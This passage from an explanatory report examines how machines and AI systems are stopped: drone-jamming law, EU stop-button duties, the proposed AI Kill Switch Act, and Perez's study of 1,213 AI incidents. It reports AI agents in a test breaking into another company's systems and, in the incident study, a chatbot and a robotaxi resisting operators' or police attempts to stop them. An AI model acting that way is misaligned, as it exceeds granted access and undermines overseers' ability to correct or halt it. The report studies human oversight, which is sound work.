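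Whether local police may jam drones is also uncertain. The criminal laws that the SAFER SKIES Act lifts don't include section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans deliberate interference with licensed radio. In July, FCC staff concluded that trained police share the federal government's immunity from that ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, challenged that conclusion in August. CTIA argues that Congress could have lifted the ban and didn't, and that the immunity covers only people acting as agents of the federal government.

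CTIA also wants a monitored trial before police forces start jamming. It wants jammers to come under a "stop buzzer" rule, which requires a contact who can end a transmission that causes interference. These requests seem modest, since counter-drone tests in Washington apparently affected airliners' collision alerts. The FCC's nationwide permission lasts 180 days, so it ends on 29 December 2026 if it began on 2 July.

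In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament went further, authorizing soldiers to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. A Lithuanian soldier can act on a drone's location without having to judge what it is about to do, as an American police officer must. This is quicker, but it doesn't help against a drone that nobody detects, like the one that crashed in Lithuania six months later.

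### Duties to build in a stop

Two European Union laws require makers to provide a stop. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop on most machines but exempts those where it wouldn't reduce the risk. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also let a supervisor stop it remotely or move it to a safe position.

The EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that act as safety components in products. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act as passed in 2024 applies this requirement to most of these systems from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that date.

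Including the safe state was a good decision, because just cutting the power would be wrong for a walking robot. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. The maker must build the button, and the business using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to suspect a risk. Public authorities can force a product off the market, but none of them can order someone to press the button.

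The main American text on weapons is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. This resembles a lost-link rule, and is the opposite of what the jammed drones over Kyiv apparently did. But the directive is one department's policy for its own weapons, so it doesn't bind other armies.

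### The AI Kill Switch Act

Twice in the summer of 2026, people in the United States had to stop AI systems without a law written for that purpose. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the end of the month. In July about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, whose security team stopped them without knowing whose they were. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later.

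On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Fines could reach $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

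The official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). At the start of October, a House subcommittee was still considering it, and Moran was its only cosponsor. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

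If thousands of robots depend on one model running on its developer's servers, an order under the bill to shut down that model would leave them all without instructions at once, much as the robotaxis in Wuhan may have lost their servers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anyone ordering a shutdown under the new bill would need to consider this too.

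### What stopped 1,213 AI failures

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied what stops harmful AI systems in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the remaining 1,400 independently. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

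In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

So what people usually mean by a kill switch accounted for only 13% of the stops.

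Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In 632 a stop was possible but something was missing, and what was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
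| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Somebody could have switched off a biased scoring program, but nobody had clear authority to make them do it. The technology to stop a car before it hit something often didn't exist. Technology was also the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision.

Only 24 of the 51 technical gaps in the physical row involved vehicles or robots. Another 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. It is plausible that physical machines mostly lack the technology to stop, but the evidence is only a few dozen cases.

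Perez acknowledges other weaknesses. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely gets reported, so the true share of failures that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%. In about 80% of cases the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez's chance-corrected score implies that two coders choosing at random, but using each category as often as the models did, would have agreed about 41% of the time. Perez gives no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

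The legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps because the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that no software can reliably screen such content would move many of those cases to the technical column, but the physical row would change little.

The 80% also depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over, but does count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The difference isn't obvious, and cases like these could move the total in either direction.

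Perez found only two incidents out of 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a chatbot kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first corrections. In the other, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. It may only have been trying to pull over, as another robotaxi was when it dragged a pedestrian a year later.

### What the law leaves out, and what Perez would add

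Perez also read 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: two each from China and South Korea, and one each from the EU, California and Vietnam. Only three of the seven concern a system that is already running. In South Korea, for example, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but no particular agency is responsible for preparing for one.

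The count leaves out vehicle codes and other laws on older activities that now use AI, though these laws matter most for many physical machines. For instance, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit under rules for cars. Seven out of 40 is therefore a fair measure of how little AI law deals with stopping, but it understates the legal powers that apply to robotaxis.

Perez argues that a single switch isn't enough because an AI agent runs in several places at once. Someone can stop the model, the tools it uses, the servers for the model or for the agent's program, the processors, or the power supply. Different companies often control these, and stopping one can leave the others running. Perez would therefore require each company to maintain a way to stop its part and to agree on a plan with the others before the system goes into use. A public agency would have emergency power over the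 companies that provide the infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would have access to the evidence needed to justify a stop.

Each emergency order would have to name the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed a new need for it. Affected companies could request a quick review. Perez also wants backup channels and ways to contain the damage when a stop fails. These proposals are sensible, though the joint plan is probably the hardest to carry out because the companies may be in different countries.

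Perez also discusses processors that work only while somebody keeps renewing their permission. This is the same idea as the relay that the Airspeeder should have had, applied to a data centre. It has the same drawback, because a missed renewal would stop a system that was working properly. If the processors ran a hospital's systems, the stoppage could be worse than the fault that the renewals guard against.

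US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a date for its return. Each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had made specified repairs and changes. Conditions for restarting receive too little attention elsewhere. Perez found no AI law that specifies who may let a stopped system resume, or on what evidence.

### How many people should be able to press the button

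The case for letting many people stop a machine is that the person who sees the danger is often not in charge. Perez's main example is the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

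So allowing many people to stop a machine doesn't guarantee that anyone will. The transit agency then ran a campaign telling riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but it was cheap and probably helped.

Trained people also fail to use a stop. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases, according to a study that Perez cites. Restricting a stop button to professionals therefore doesn't ensure that they press it in time.

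The case for narrow authority is that every extra person who can stop a machine may stop it needlessly, by mistake or on purpose. Washington's transit agency once avoided publicizing the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks that would make riders fall. It put up signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Those delays are a nuisance, but a minor one if the alarms save even one life.

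The price is much higher when one order can stop many machines. Suppose that each person who holds a stop code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. If 20 people can stop a whole fleet of robotaxis, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year is about 0.2%. If 10,000 people can, it is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Wrongly stopping one car usually delays its passengers, but wrongly stopping 800 could block ambulances across a city. It therefore makes sense to let almost anyone stop the machine in front of them, but to let very few people stop a fleet. A button on the Cruise car would have let rescuers immobilise it without calling the remote centre, and a prankster who pressed it would have stopped only that car.

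Some industries separate the right to raise an alarm from the right to order a stop. In California refineries, any employee can recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one, because stopping a chemical process suddenly can cause an explosion. On British trains, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to a platform where people can get out safely. Separating the two rights leaves the decision to someone who knows more, but the person who raised the alarm has to know that it worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

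It is unwise to give many people the authority to stop drones, because mistakes are likely and dangerous. Training a few officers and letting others veto their decisions is reasonable at a stadium, where most drones are harmless. That arrangement is harder to defend at a site under real threat of attack if the nearest trained officer is an hour away. The government could reduce this problem by training many more officers without relaxing the conditions for using force.
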